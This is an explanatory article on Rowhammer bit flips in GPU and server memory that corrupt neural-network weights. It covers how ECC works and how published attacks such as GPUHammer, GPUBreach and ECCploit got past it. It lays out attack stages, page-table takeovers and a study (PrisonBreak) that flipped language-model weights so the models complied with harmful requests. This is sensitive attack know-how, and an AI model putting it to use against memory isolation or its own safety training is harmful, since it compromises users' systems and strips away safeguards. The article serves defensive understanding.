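# Error-correcting memory and system-level defences against bit flips in model weights

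## How can reading memory change a model's weights?

A trained neural network consists mainly of numbers called weights, which are stored in memory chips as ones and zeros while the network runs. A bit flip turns a one into a zero or a zero into a one. Flips can happen by accident, when a cosmic ray strikes a chip or a component wears out, but they can also be caused deliberately. A program can change data it has no permission to access by reading its own memory, physically next to that data, often enough and in the right order. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. A single flip in the wrong weight bit can leave an image classifier no better than guessing.

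System-level defences act on the memory that holds a network's weights instead of altering the network to tolerate errors, as some other defences do. They include error-correcting codes (ECC), which store extra bits that let the hardware find and repair some errors. Others refresh the memory chips more often or target the refreshes better, count how often each part of the memory is activated, or use software to keep different customers' data physically apart.

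The problem became public in 2014, through work at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel Labs. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) summarises that study, in which 110 of the 129 memory modules tested produced flips, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. An ordinary program without administrator rights could cause the flips. Mutlu (2023), who co-authored the 2014 study, wrote in *Retrospective* that nobody had yet found a solution that was both efficient and completely secure. For most of the decade after 2014, researchers attacked the main memory of ordinary processors. Then Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped bits in the memory of a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most large models run.

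### Cells, rows and refresh

The memory here is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Each cell stores one bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, behind a transistor that works as a gate. A full capacitor means 1 in some cells and 0 in others. The cells are arranged in rows, and each row has a wire, called the wordline, that opens all its gates at once. Many thousands of rows make up a bank, and a chip has several banks that work in parallel.

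GPUs use two kinds of DRAM: graphics memory (GDDR) on consumer and workstation cards, and stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on most data-centre accelerators. Lin and colleagues measured 2-kilobyte rows on NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6, and 1-kilobyte rows on the A100, a data-centre accelerator. A 2-kilobyte row can hold 1,024 weights of 16 bits each. The memory controller, the circuit that sends commands to the memory, spreads consecutive addresses over different banks, so it is hard to tell from a program's addresses which rows are neighbours on the chip. A row of weights may therefore sit beside a row that belongs to another user's program.

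To read any data, the controller must first activate, or open, the whole row that contains it. Activation copies the row's contents into the bank's row buffer, a strip of amplifiers, and the buffer then sends the requested bytes to the processor. All the rows in a bank share one buffer, so the controller must close one row before opening another.

Charge leaks out of the capacitors even when the memory is not in use, so the controller issues refresh commands, each of which restores the charge in a subset of the rows. In GDDR6, the refresh interval, the time between two commands, is at most 1.9 microseconds, and every row is refreshed within a refresh window of 32 milliseconds. Older main memory typically allows 64 milliseconds. A refresh reads a cell and writes back the value it found. If the cell has already flipped, the refresh reinforces the wrong value, and a model's weight stays wrong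 until a program rewrites it.

### How repeated activation drains a neighbour

Opening a row raises the voltage on its wordline, and closing it lowers the voltage. When this happens many thousands of times in rapid succession, some cells in nearby rows leak charge far faster than usual. A cell that loses enough charge before its next refresh reads as the opposite value. The row that is opened repeatedly is called the aggressor row, and the row whose bits flip is called the victim row.

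Reading can flip bits when it makes the memory controller repeatedly close and reopen rows, but reading in itself is harmless. Kim and colleagues showed this in 2014 with two short programs on ordinary computers. One kept closing and reopening rows, and it flipped thousands of bits on three Intel machines and a few dozen on an AMD machine without writing to memory. The other read just as persistently from a row that stayed open, and flipped none. The researchers also found that a given cell flips only from its charged state to its discharged state, as expected if the cause is lost charge.

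The reason neighbouring cells leak is less settled. A later review, *RowHammer* (2019), lists three causes that at least two large manufacturers have confirmed as possible. The changing voltage may couple electromagnetically into the next wordline and push its gates slightly open; current may pass through unintended bridges between cells; or toggling the wire for a long time may damage it. In *Revisiting DRAM Read Disturbance*, Luo, Yüksel and colleagues (2025) found that measurements on real chips did not fully agree with simulations of the devices. They suspect either that the usual methods for working out a chip's internal layout fail on modern DDR4 or that the simulations miss an important mechanism.

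The disturbance usually reaches only a few rows, typically two to four according to *ColumnKeeper* (2026). But *ColumnDisturb* (2025), which covered 216 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 chips, reports that hammering can also disturb cells that share a column with the aggressor row, across as many as three of the blocks that make up a bank. Holding a row open for a long time also causes disturbance, which is called RowPress. In the six HBM2 chips that *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) examined, keeping the aggressor row open for as long as the rules permit cut the number of activations needed to flip a bit by a factor of about a thousand. A defence that only counts activations can therefore underestimate the danger.

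### The falling threshold

To flip a bit in a victim row, an attacker has to reach the Rowhammer threshold, the smallest number of activations of an aggressor row that causes a flip, before the victim row is next refreshed. The lowest threshold in the 2014 tests was 139,000 activations. At one activation every 55 nanoseconds, that takes under 8 milliseconds of the 64-millisecond refresh window.

The threshold has since dropped a long way. In *Revisiting RowHammer*, Kim, Patel and colleagues (2020) tested 1,580 chips of three types and found it as low as 10,000 in DDR4, the main memory of most computers at the time, and 4,800 in LPDDR4, the low-power memory of phones. They attribute the drop to smaller cells, which hold less charge and sit closer together. The first line of the table below comes from the 2014 study, the last from GPUHammer and the others from the 2020 tests.

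| Memory | Lowest threshold found | What the count means |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3, 2014 study | 139,000 | activations of one aggressor row |
| DDR3, older chips | 69,200 | activations of each of two rows around the victim |
| DDR3, newer chips | 22,400 | same |
| DDR4, older chips | 17,500 | same |
| DDR4, newer chips | 10,000 | same |
| LPDDR4, older chips | 16,800 | same |
| LPDDR4, newer chips | 4,800 | same |
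| GDDR6 on an A6000 | 12,300 | activations of one aggressor row |

The often-quoted series 139,000, 10,000, 4,800 mixes two different measures. The first figure counts activations of a single row, while the other two count activations of each of two rows on either side of the victim, so 4,800 means 9,600 activations in total. The comparable figure for old DDR3 is 69,200, which makes the drop to 4,800 about fourteenfold, not the twenty-nine-fold that the usual series suggests. The LPDDR4 figures may make the chips look more resistant than they are, because the researchers could not switch off the chips' internal error correction, which hides the first isolated flips.

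There is less evidence for GPUs. Lin and colleagues derived the threshold of 12,300 row openings from eight bit flips on one card, and cite roughly 20,000 for HBM2 from other people's tests. But even with a threshold of 12,300, refreshing the memory gives little protection. They measured a refresh window of about 23 milliseconds on the A6000, during which a bank can open rows some 500,000 times, or forty times the threshold.

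A single threshold for a chip is also a simplification. Rows differ because manufacturing is uneven, and the same row gives different results from one measurement to the next. In *HARE*, Bostancı, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) measured 3,000 rows per module 2,000 times each, and in one module the lowest value did not appear until round 1,539. This variation undermines any defence tuned to a measured threshold. In 99.9% of their simulated trials, a system that measured only once suffered an error that the chip's own ECC could not repair. With a 20% safety margin, the figure was still 66.8%, and they had to halve the threshold for which they configured the defence to make the risk negligible.

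### What one flip does to a weight

The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits and how the format encodes a number. FP16, a common 16-bit format, has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The exponent field holds a whole number *E*, and the format scales the value by 2 to the power *E* − 15. A typical small weight of 2⁻⁶, about 0.016, has *E* = 9, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the leading bit changes the field to 11001, which is 25, so the weight becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

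Bfloat16, the other common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and an offset of 127, so the same weight has *E* = 121. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to *E*, which changes the weight from 2⁻⁶ to 2¹²², roughly 5 followed by 36 zeros. A network layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, so one such weight makes its product far larger than the rest of the sum. By contrast, flipping the lowest fraction bit of an FP16 weight changes it by at most a tenth of a percent.

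The direction of the flip also matters. In both formats, the top exponent bit of every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude is 0, so only a flip from 0 to 1 can make such a weight extremely large. A memory cell that fails from 1 to 0 has no effect at that position. Six of the eight flips that Lin and colleagues found on the A6000 went from 0 to 1.

Many deployed models use quantization, storing their weights as 8-bit integers that are each multiplied by a common scale. In signed 8-bit form, the top bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns 3 into −125. With a scale of 0.01, the weight moves from 0.03 to −1.25. That is a large error, but no flip can push the weight outside the range that eight bits cover.

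This cap has led people to regard quantized models as fairly safe from stray flips. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, show that this reasoning fails for some of a model's numbers. Quantized models keep a few small sets of numbers at high precision, such as the normalization weights of language models or the biases that a layer adds to its outputs, which are often 32-bit integers. Flipping a high bit of a 32-bit bias can change it by a billion steps. Across six image and audio networks, the average squared change in the network's raw scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a random flip in a typical set of biases as for one in a typical set of 8-bit weights.

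### What the attacker can do

In most published attacks, the attacker runs ordinary, unprivileged code on the device that holds the model. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe two versions of this for GPUs in *GPUThor*. In one, the attacker is one of several cloud customers who take turns on the same GPU. In the other, there is a single user, and a process with few rights tries to take over the whole machine by corrupting the tables the GPU uses to track who owns which memory. Someone who can only send questions to a hosted model is not in this position, and neither is a customer whose data never share a memory bank with anyone else's.

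The attack has three stages. First, the attacker hammers their own memory and records which cells flip and in which direction. This record is useful because the same cells tend to flip again. In the 2014 tests, more than 70% of the failing cells failed in all ten rounds. Next, the attacker releases the piece of memory containing the weak cell and gets the system to give it to the victim's program, which fills it with weights. Researchers call this memory massaging, and it works because many memory managers reuse released memory in a predictable order. Finally, the attacker hammers the neighbouring rows, which they still hold. The attacker never accesses an address belonging to the victim, so the usual access checks don't stop the attack.

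A targeted flip is one whose position the attacker has chosen for the harm it does. The classic method uses the weights and some test data to compute which bit flips would raise the model's error most, then tries to make those flips. Random faults can hit any bit, and in a quantized network they nearly always hit a harmless one, since 8-bit weights make up 90.3% to 99.8% of the stored parameter bits in the networks Abumandour and colleagues studied. But a specific bit is hard to flip. If one memory cell in a hundred million is weak and the attacker searches a gibibyte, they estimate a 0.26% chance of finding a cell that fits one exact bit. The chance rises to at least 94.8% if any bit in the sensitive high-precision numbers will do. Their attack requires knowing the model's architecture but not its weights, so keeping the weights secret protects a model less than it once seemed to.

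### Where a system can intervene

*Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) sorts the measures that prevent bit flips into three kinds: refreshing victim rows, slowing down accesses to aggressor rows, and physically separating the two. Repairing flips after they occur is a fourth way for a system to intervene.

The earliest point at which a defence can act is the disturbance itself. A manufacturer can build cells that leak less, or the memory controller can limit activations so that no row reaches the threshold for flipping bits in its neighbours within a refresh window. If the disturbance does occur, the system can still restore the victim row's charge by refreshing it before a bit flips. It can refresh all rows more often, or only the neighbours of frequently activated rows, as the Target Row Refresh trackers inside modern chips do. Both approaches depend on a threshold that varies from row to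 row and changes over time.

Separation targets the second stage of the attack. If an attacker's rows never lie close to the rows that hold weights, hammering damages only the attacker's own data or empty space. This requires knowing how addresses map to physical rows, which vendors do not publish. The column effect also shows that distance in rows may not be the only factor that determines what hammering damages.

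ECC repairs bit flips after they happen. When a program reads data, the hardware checks it against the extra bits and corrects the error if it is small enough. Accidental faults mostly are, because they tend to flip single bits far apart. Hammering a weak chip can flip several bits close together. In their 2020 tests, Kim and colleagues found as many as four flips in a single 64-bit word at a rate of one flipped bit per million, while common codes can correct only one flip per word.

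## Which models and memory chips have been hit in experiments?

Researchers first attacked neural networks in the main memory of ordinary processors. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) simulated the bit flips and, according to Lin and colleagues in *GPUHammer*, found that almost half of a network's weights were vulnerable to serious damage from a single flip in the top exponent bit. In *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan used Rowhammer to cause real flips in quantized networks. A single flip can change an 8-bit weight only by a limited amount, so they chose a chain of bits whose combined effect ruined the network's accuracy.

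Most large models run on GPUs, and GPUHammer showed that GPU memory can be hammered too. This had been uncertain because a read takes about 300 nanoseconds on a GPU, against about 60 on an ordinary processor, and the refresh window is shorter. Both make it harder for an attacker to reach the threshold before the memory is refreshed, but the GPU's ability to run many reads in parallel makes up for this.

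### Eight flips on one workstation card

Lin and colleagues tested three GPUs with ECC off, hammering four banks of each for about 30 hours per bank. Only the 48 GB RTX A6000 had bit flips. It had eight, each in a different row, with at least one in every bank. The threshold of 12,300 comes from three cells that flipped after 12,000 to 13,000 activations of a single row. The other five cells took 15,000 to 16,000.

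The search found eight weak cells in four banks of an A6000. Those banks hold only 512 megabytes, about 1% of the card's memory. If the other banks are similar, the same search across the whole card would find about 770 weak cells.

To measure the effect on a model, the team ran five image classifiers with FP16 weights, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested four of the weak cells, which all flip from 0 to 1, one at a time. Each FP16 weight takes up two bytes, so a given cell always holds the same bit position of whichever weight is stored there. Two of the cells held the top exponent bit and two held fraction bits. For each cell and model, they made 50 attempts, shifting the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight. The table gives the lowest accuracy they recorded for one cell of each kind.

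| Model | Accuracy without a flip | Top exponent bit flipped | Lowest fraction bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

Guessing among 1,000 categories gives an accuracy of 0.1%, so one exponent flip left each of the five models no better than chance. These are the worst results from 50 attempts, but the relative loss of accuracy, averaged over the five models, was already 20% after two attempts and more than 99% after eight.

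Models with 32-bit weights suffered little damage, because none of the eight cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number. The researchers expect that searching more banks would find one that does. They did not test bfloat16, but its top exponent bit is in the same position as FP16's, so the same two cells would hit it.

The memory massaging depended on the victim's software. The attacker and the victim both got their memory from RAPIDS, a widely used memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. NVIDIA's standard allocator waits longer to reuse it, and the team left attacks on that allocator for later work.

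### Attacking page tables instead of weights

Three attacks published in 2026 instead targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where in physical memory each program's own addresses lead. The GPU relies on these tables to keep one program out of another's data, but it stores them in the same DRAM as everything else. A flip can change an entry in the attacker's own page table so that it leads to memory that holds page tables. The attacker can then edit those tables and gain access to any location in the GPU's memory.

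An attacker who controls the page tables can read a model's weights and write any value into any of them. This is worse than GPUHammer, which could change a weight only if a weak cell stored one of its bits, and only in the direction that cell flips. A defence that covers only the rows holding weights does not prevent this attack.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, found 34 flips in six banks of an A6000, nine of them in positions usable for such an attack. Finding each usable cell took about three hours. Once they had one, they gained control of the GPU's memory in 17 seconds on average. They then copied a language model's weights out of a running server. In another test, they changed one instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that multiplies matrices. This cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% and changed their speed by less than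 7%. The weights were unchanged, so checking them for tampering would not have revealed the attack.

Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, took over an A6000 and then gained read and write access to all of the host computer's main memory, in 63 seconds on average. Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, gained the same access on an RTX 3060, a common desktop card, by corrupting a page directory, which points to the page tables.

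All three attacks run as unprivileged code, and enabling ECC would have stopped them because they rely on single flips. (In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues later got past ECC on an A6000.) But ECC is off by default on GDDR6 cards, and the GPUBreach team found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off. GPUBreach also requires unified virtual memory, which lets the processor and the GPU share a set of addresses. NVIDIA has supported this feature on every GPU since its Pascal generation, although some virtual-machine configurations switch it off.

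The attacks differ in whether they can get past the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge reach main memory only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default in BIOS settings according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on. It tampers with data in the small part of main memory that the GPU is allowed to write to, which NVIDIA's driver accepts as valid, and this gave the attackers full administrator rights. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* describes GeForge as working "even when IOMMU is disabled", which wrongly implies that disabling the IOMMU makes the attack harder.

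The IOMMU does not protect weights in GPU memory, because it does not control a GPU's access to its own DRAM. It does affect recovery, because an attacker who has taken over the whole machine may also be able to alter the stored copy that an operator would normally reload to repair a damaged model.

### Which GPUs have produced flips?

The table lists the GPUs that these groups tested for real flips. For the RTX A6000, it shows results from the largest survey. Every other group that hammered an A6000 also found flips.

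| GPU | Memory | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips on 16 of 17 cards | Hu and colleagues |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | Flips on all three models | Lin and colleagues, for GPUThor |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | More than 1,100 flips | Wan and colleagues |
| RTX 3080 (laptop) | GDDR6 | None found | Lin and colleagues, for GPUHammer |
| L4 | GDDR6 | None found | Lin and colleagues, for GPUBreach |
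| RTX 6000 Ada | GDDR6X, according to the testers | None found on 8 cards | Hu and colleagues |
| A100 | HBM2e | None found | Lin and colleagues, for GPUHammer |

Hu and colleagues hammered each card in their survey for six hours. The 16 vulnerable A6000s varied widely, from 1.17 to 20.5 flips an hour, or 7 to 123 flips per card. The remaining A6000 showed no flips, so testing it alone would have suggested that the model was safe. When they hammered the rows on both sides of a victim row, about 8,500 activations were enough to flip the weakest cells, somewhat fewer than the 10,000 that Kim and colleagues found in DDR4, counted the same way.

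On the card that the team studied most closely, 347 of 379 flips went from 0 to 1, the more harmful direction for weights.

The GDDRHammer paper reports no bit flips on any of the eight cards tested from NVIDIA's Ada generation, the successor to Ampere, even after the researchers adjusted their method to the newer card's refresh timing and tried other arrangements of rows. TechSpot's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control* nevertheless lists Ada cards as vulnerable to GDDRHammer. The mistake is easy to make because the paper describes a study of 25 cards "across Ampere and Ada architectures", which covers every card tested, not just the vulnerable ones. It is also easy to confuse the RTX A6000, an Ampere card, with the RTX 6000 Ada.

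Two other facts may have added to the impression that Ada cards are affected, though neither is evidence of Rowhammer flips on one. The GPUBreach paper cites an NVIDIA security notice as indicating that Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may all be affected, but the notice reports no flips. The GPUBreach team also ran the last stage of their attack on an L4, an Ada card, but they simulated the bit flip in software because they had seen no Rowhammer flips on that card. This showed that the driver weakness exists on the L4 too, but not whether Rowhammer can flip bits in its memory.

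### What it means when a card shows no flips

A failed search for bit flips shows that one method, run for a certain time on certain banks, did not work. Methods for GPUs have improved very quickly, so a card that showed no flips in 2025 may only have faced a weak attack. Hu and colleagues ran GPUHammer's code on their own A6000 and found 11 flips in four banks, while their technique found 379 in the same banks. GPUThor has since produced more than 14,000 per bank on an A6000, where GPUHammer had found two.

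That applies most clearly to the laptop RTX 3080, which uses GDDR6 like all the cards whose bits did flip. Lin and colleagues suggest that its particular chips may have a higher threshold. The A100 result is hard to interpret for other reasons. The four banks they hammered hold 128 megabytes in total, well under 1% of the card's memory, and HBM2e has error correction inside the chip that could have repaired single flips before the researchers saw them. Researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips on dedicated test equipment, so HBM as such is not immune.

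The evidence on the RTX 6000 Ada is better, because it comes from eight cards and a method that had worked on nearly every A6000. Hu and colleagues take the absence of flips as a sign that the newer memory has much stronger built-in protection. That is plausible, but a higher threshold would produce the same result, and they did not establish which explanation is right. The sample is also small, and all eight cards had Samsung memory. If 31% of such cards were vulnerable to this method, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that eight chosen at random would all show no flips.

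A buyer can reasonably prefer a card that showed no bit flips in testing. That result is still a poor reason to leave ECC off, because without knowing the threshold at which flips begin, the buyer can't tell how close the card is to failing.

### Real flips in language models

Much of the research on damaged networks injects faults in software. The experimenter changes a bit in the stored weights and measures the effect. This shows how sensitive a model is, but the experimenter can choose any bit, and real memory allows far less choice. Of the four cells that Lin and colleagues tried on their A6000, only two did any harm, and those two could flip a bit only from 0 to 1.

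The page-table attacks fall somewhere in between. On the A6000 and the RTX 3060, a real flip gave the attacker access, and software did the rest with ordinary reads and writes. The results therefore show much of what an attacker can do after one flip, but they are weak evidence of how a model would perform with the flips that hammering its weights would cause.

In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) built on GPUHammer and also flipped bits in the weights of language models. They used Rowhammer on an A6000 with ECC off to make five open models comply with most of the harmful requests in a standard test.

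## How does error-correcting memory work, and how was it first defeated?

Nearly all the GPU attacks described so far ran with ECC off. With ECC on, the result depends on how many bits flip within one codeword, a block of data bits stored together with the check bits that protect it. The standard scheme for memory is SECDED, short for single error correction, double error detection. The hardware repairs one flip per codeword and detects two, but it isn't guaranteed to correct or detect three.

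The idea of error correction came from computers that ran unattended. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, described two machines at a US proving ground that together contained 8,900 relays, two or three of which failed every day. The machines could detect a failure but not repair it, so calculations left running overnight or at weekends often stopped. Hamming worked out how a machine could locate an isolated fault, correct it and carry on.

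### A code with four data bits

The simplest check is a parity bit, an extra bit chosen so that the total number of ones is even. If one bit flips, the total becomes odd. But the parity bit doesn't show which bit flipped, and a second flip makes the total even again. Hamming's code uses several parity checks, each over a different set of bits, so the combination of failed checks shows which bit flipped.

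Four data bits need three such checks, which makes seven positions. The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Every position number is a sum of some of the numbers 1, 2 and 4 (for instance, 5 is 1 + 4), and each check covers the positions whose sum includes its own number:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
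- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

A flip in position 5 therefore makes checks 1 and 4 fail, and adding 1 and 4 gives the position of the flipped bit. Engineers call the pattern of failed checks the syndrome.

UW-Madison's *Error Detection and Error Correction Through Redundancy*, a course note, uses the data bits 1010 as its example. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold 1, 0, 1 and 0. Checks 1 and 4 each have a single 1 among their data positions, so their check bits must be 1 to make each total even. Check 2 has two 1s, so its check bit is 0. The seven bits are 1011010.

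SECDED adds one more bit, in position 8, to make the number of ones in the whole codeword even. The first seven bits contain four ones, so position 8 gets a 0 and the codeword is 10110100. When a program reads the data, the memory controller recomputes all the checks. The table shows what happens after various flips.

| Flipped positions | Word in memory | Failed checks | Sum | Number of ones | Controller's response |
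|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10110100 | none | 0 | even | returns 1010 |
| 3 | 10010100 | 1 and 2 | 3 | odd | flips position 3 back, returns 1010 |
| 3 and 5 | 10011100 | 2 and 4 | 6 | even | reports an uncorrectable error |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 00011100 | 1, 2 and 4 | 7 | odd | flips position 7, returns 0111 |
| 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 00011110 | none | 0 | even | returns 0111 |

One flip makes the number of ones odd, and the failed checks add up to the position of the flipped bit. Two flips leave the number of ones even but make some checks fail, which can't happen if all eight bits are correct. Here the failed checks add up to 6, although the bit in position 6 is correct. Without the eighth bit, the controller would treat this as a single flip in position 6 and flip that bit too, creating a third error.

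Three flips make the number of ones odd again, so the controller treats them as a single flip. The failed checks add up to 7, so it changes the bit at position 7, which was correct. Three of the four data bits are now wrong, but every check passes and the hardware records a successful repair. This is called a miscorrection, and in this small code every possible set of three flips causes one.

This happens because valid codewords differ in at least four positions, and some differ in exactly four. A word with three flips differs from its original codeword in three positions but from another codeword in only one, and the controller corrects the word to the nearest codeword. Four flips can turn one codeword into another, as in the last line of the table. Of the 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight, 14 do this.

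Hamming pointed out that a designer can trade some correction for more detection. If the controller never repaired anything, the same eight-bit code would detect any three flips. Repair keeps a machine running through an isolated fault, but it also turns three flips into silent data corruption, in which the controller delivers wrong data as if they were correct. According to UW-Madison, repair is worthwhile under the assumptions that errors occur randomly, single errors are more likely than multiple ones, and no codeword has more than two errors.

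### From 8 bits to 72

The small code stores four check bits for four data bits. Longer codewords need far fewer check bits per data bit. Of the *r* check bits in a SECDED codeword, one records whether the number of ones is even, and the other *r* − 1 locate the flip. Those *r* − 1 checks can pass or fail in 2^(*r*−1) combinations, and each position needs its own combination. (In the example, a flip at position 8 causes none of the three checks to fail.) A SECDED codeword with *r* check bits can therefore be at most 2^(*r*−1) bits long, including the check bits.

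Hamming proved that no other arrangement does better. If any two codewords in an *n*-bit code differ in at least four positions, deleting one position leaves codewords of *n* − 1 bits that still differ in at least three. No word can then be within one flip of two codewords, so each codeword and the *n* − 1 words one flip away from it form a group of *n* words that overlaps no other group. Since only 2^(*n*−1) words exist, there can be at most 2^(*n*−1)/*n* codewords. A code with *n* − *r* data bits needs 2^(*n*−*r*) codewords, so *n* can't exceed 2^(*r*−1).

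Eight is the smallest number of check bits that satisfies this limit for 64 data bits. Seven check bits allow a codeword of at most 64 bits, but the codeword would need 71. Eight allow up to 128, and the codeword needs only 72. Servers with DDR3 or DDR4 memory usually use this arrangement, with extra chips on the memory modules to hold the check bits. The check bits add 12.5% to the memory needed for the data.

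The limit also makes it easy to check claims about a memory system. For example, Lin and colleagues' work on GPUs assumes that 8 check bits protect 128 data bits. That makes 136 bits in total, 8 more than the limit allows for a code that corrects every single flip and detects every double flip.

A 72-bit codeword uses only 72 of its 128 combinations, one for each bit position. Some sets of three flips therefore produce an unused combination, and the controller reports an error instead of making a false repair. If triple flips are spread evenly over the combinations, slightly more than half still cause a miscorrection.

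Real controllers often use a variant without a separate bit for overall parity. *Optimised decoding of odd-weight single error correction double error detection codes* (Reviriego, Pontarelli and Maestro, 2013) explains that in this variant, an odd number of checks cover each bit. A single flip therefore makes an odd number of checks fail, while two flips always make an even number fail, so the controller can tell them apart. Three flips also make an odd number fail, so the controller can mistake them for a single flip.

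### When an error comes to light

The controller checks a codeword only when something reads it. A refresh doesn't use the check bits, so a flipped bit can stay in memory undetected until a program reads the data. The controller soon detects a flip in the weights of a busy model because they are read repeatedly, but flips can accumulate unnoticed while a model is idle. A second flip in the same codeword makes the first impossible to correct.

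Many servers therefore scrub their memory. The controller goes through every address in the background, reads each codeword, corrects any single flip and writes the result back. This works very well against accidental faults. If random flips go unrepaired in 16 gibibytes of memory, which holds about 2.1 billion codewords of 64 data bits each, it takes about 58,000 flips on average before two fall in the same codeword. This is a version of the birthday problem, which asks how many people must gather before two share a birthday. Blaum (1985) noted the link in a thesis that estimated the average lifetime of SECDED memory. Scrubbing only has to finish each round well before that many flips build up.

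Scrubbing is far too slow to stop Rowhammer. *Exploiting Correcting Codes*, by Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, reports that a full pass takes a few hours, whereas hammering has to succeed within one refresh window, which lasts milliseconds. An attacker can therefore cause all the flips they need between two scrubs.

If the controller finds an error it can't repair, it alerts the operating system. Depending on the configuration, the system restarts the machine, kills the affected program or stops using that piece of memory. For years, many people therefore regarded ECC as a good defence against Rowhammer. According to VUSec's *ECCploit*, they believed an attacker might be able to crash a machine with ECC memory but could not take it over.

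### ECCploit on DDR3 servers

In 2019, Cojocar and colleagues in the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam showed that this was wrong. They studied one AMD Opteron and three Intel Xeon server processors with DDR3 memory. Their attacker runs code without administrator rights and can't read the machine's error reports.

Such an attacker has to know the code, and the public documents were incomplete and partly inaccurate. The team worked out the codes by causing single-bit errors on their own machines and recording the syndromes. They caused some of the errors by inserting syringe needles into the memory socket. Because all the checks are parity checks, the syndromes of single flips determine the syndrome of any combination of flips, and therefore the whole code. Two of the Xeons reported too little information for this method, so the team chilled their memory modules to preserve the contents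 and read the check bits in another computer. The team recovered the complete codes of the Opteron and one Xeon, and the codes of the other two Xeons with a few mistakes. The code has to be worked out only once for each processor model.

The Opteron's code was stronger than plain SECDED. It protected 128 data bits with 16 check bits and could repair any number of flips within the same group of eight bits. But three flips in certain positions could go undetected if one of them was in a check bit, as could four flips in the data bits alone. On the Xeon whose code was fully decoded, an undetected error required four flips within 64 data bits.

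In practice the Xeon was easier to attack. With a standard installation of Debian Linux 9, it neither crashed nor reported the error to the operating system when the hardware found one it could not correct. The researchers attribute this to a driver that failed to set up error reporting. Two flips were therefore enough for an attack, because the error-correcting code detected them but the system did not respond.

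The attacker still had to find weak cells. An attacker who hammers a row and reads it back gets correct data, because the controller has already repaired the flip, and a careless attempt that flips two bits may crash the machine. But a repair slows the read, so the attacker can locate single flips by timing reads. In one test, reading a word that needed correction took 563 times as long as reading an intact one. On another system the difference was only about 1%, but repeated measurements could still detect it.

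The researchers could also choose which weak cells flipped, because a flip depends on the data in the neighbouring rows, which the attacker controls. They searched for cells one at a time, so that each trial caused at most an error that ECC could correct, which made the search safer for the attacker. They then made several of the cells they had found flip together, in a combination that the code would miss.

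The team carried out complete attacks on the Xeon with the faulty error reporting, where they found 265 usable combinations of flips. They repeated three earlier attacks, which targeted page tables, an RSA key used for logging in, and sudo, the Linux program that grants administrator rights. The table gives the time needed to find suitable flips. Because this Xeon kept running after uncorrectable errors, the attacker could observe multiple flips directly. The last two columns give the times for an attacker who has to rely on the delay, measured for single words or for whole rows.

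| Aim | No ECC | ECC, errors observed directly | ECC, delay of single words | ECC, delay of whole rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 265 usable places | at most 1 minute | 4 hours | 6 days | 8 weeks |
| Find one suited to page tables | under 2 seconds | 19 minutes | 12 hours | 4 days |
| Alter an RSA key | under 1 minute | 2 hours | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| Get past the check in sudo | 6 minutes | 32 minutes | 12 hours | 4 days |

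So ECC made the full search 240 to 80,000 times as long. That is an obstacle for an attacker with an hour on a shared machine, but a cloud customer can rent the same server for weeks. After the search, the attacks took seconds or minutes, about as long as without ECC.

The page-table attack gave access to memory that the attacker had no right to use in 39.9% of attempts. In 2.5% it went further and reached a page table. The other attempts changed nothing and caused no crash. An earlier attack of the same kind on machines without ECC had reached a page table 5% of the time, so ECC cut the success rate by about half. In the RSA attack, the flips changed the public key, which is hard to split into its prime factors, to a number that is often easier to factor. Within an hour of computing, the team could factor 45.1% of the 1,024-bit keys and 28.7% of the 4,096-bit keys. Anyone who can factor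 the changed key can work out a matching private key.

These results depend partly on the faulty error reporting. The attack on sudo used only two flips, which would have crashed a correctly configured machine. The evidence for such machines comes mostly from counting how often weak cells lie where their flips would go undetected. Cojocar and colleagues bought ECC modules with chips from four manufacturers, and only one manufacturer's module had flips that could get past the codes. On that module, 0.12% of the rows contained a combination that the Opteron would miss, and 0.06% contained one that the Xeon would miss even with working error reports. They also checked published records of flips in 14 desktop modules, which use the same kinds of chips as ECC modules. Ten had combinations that the Opteron's code would miss, and in the worst module these affected half the rows.

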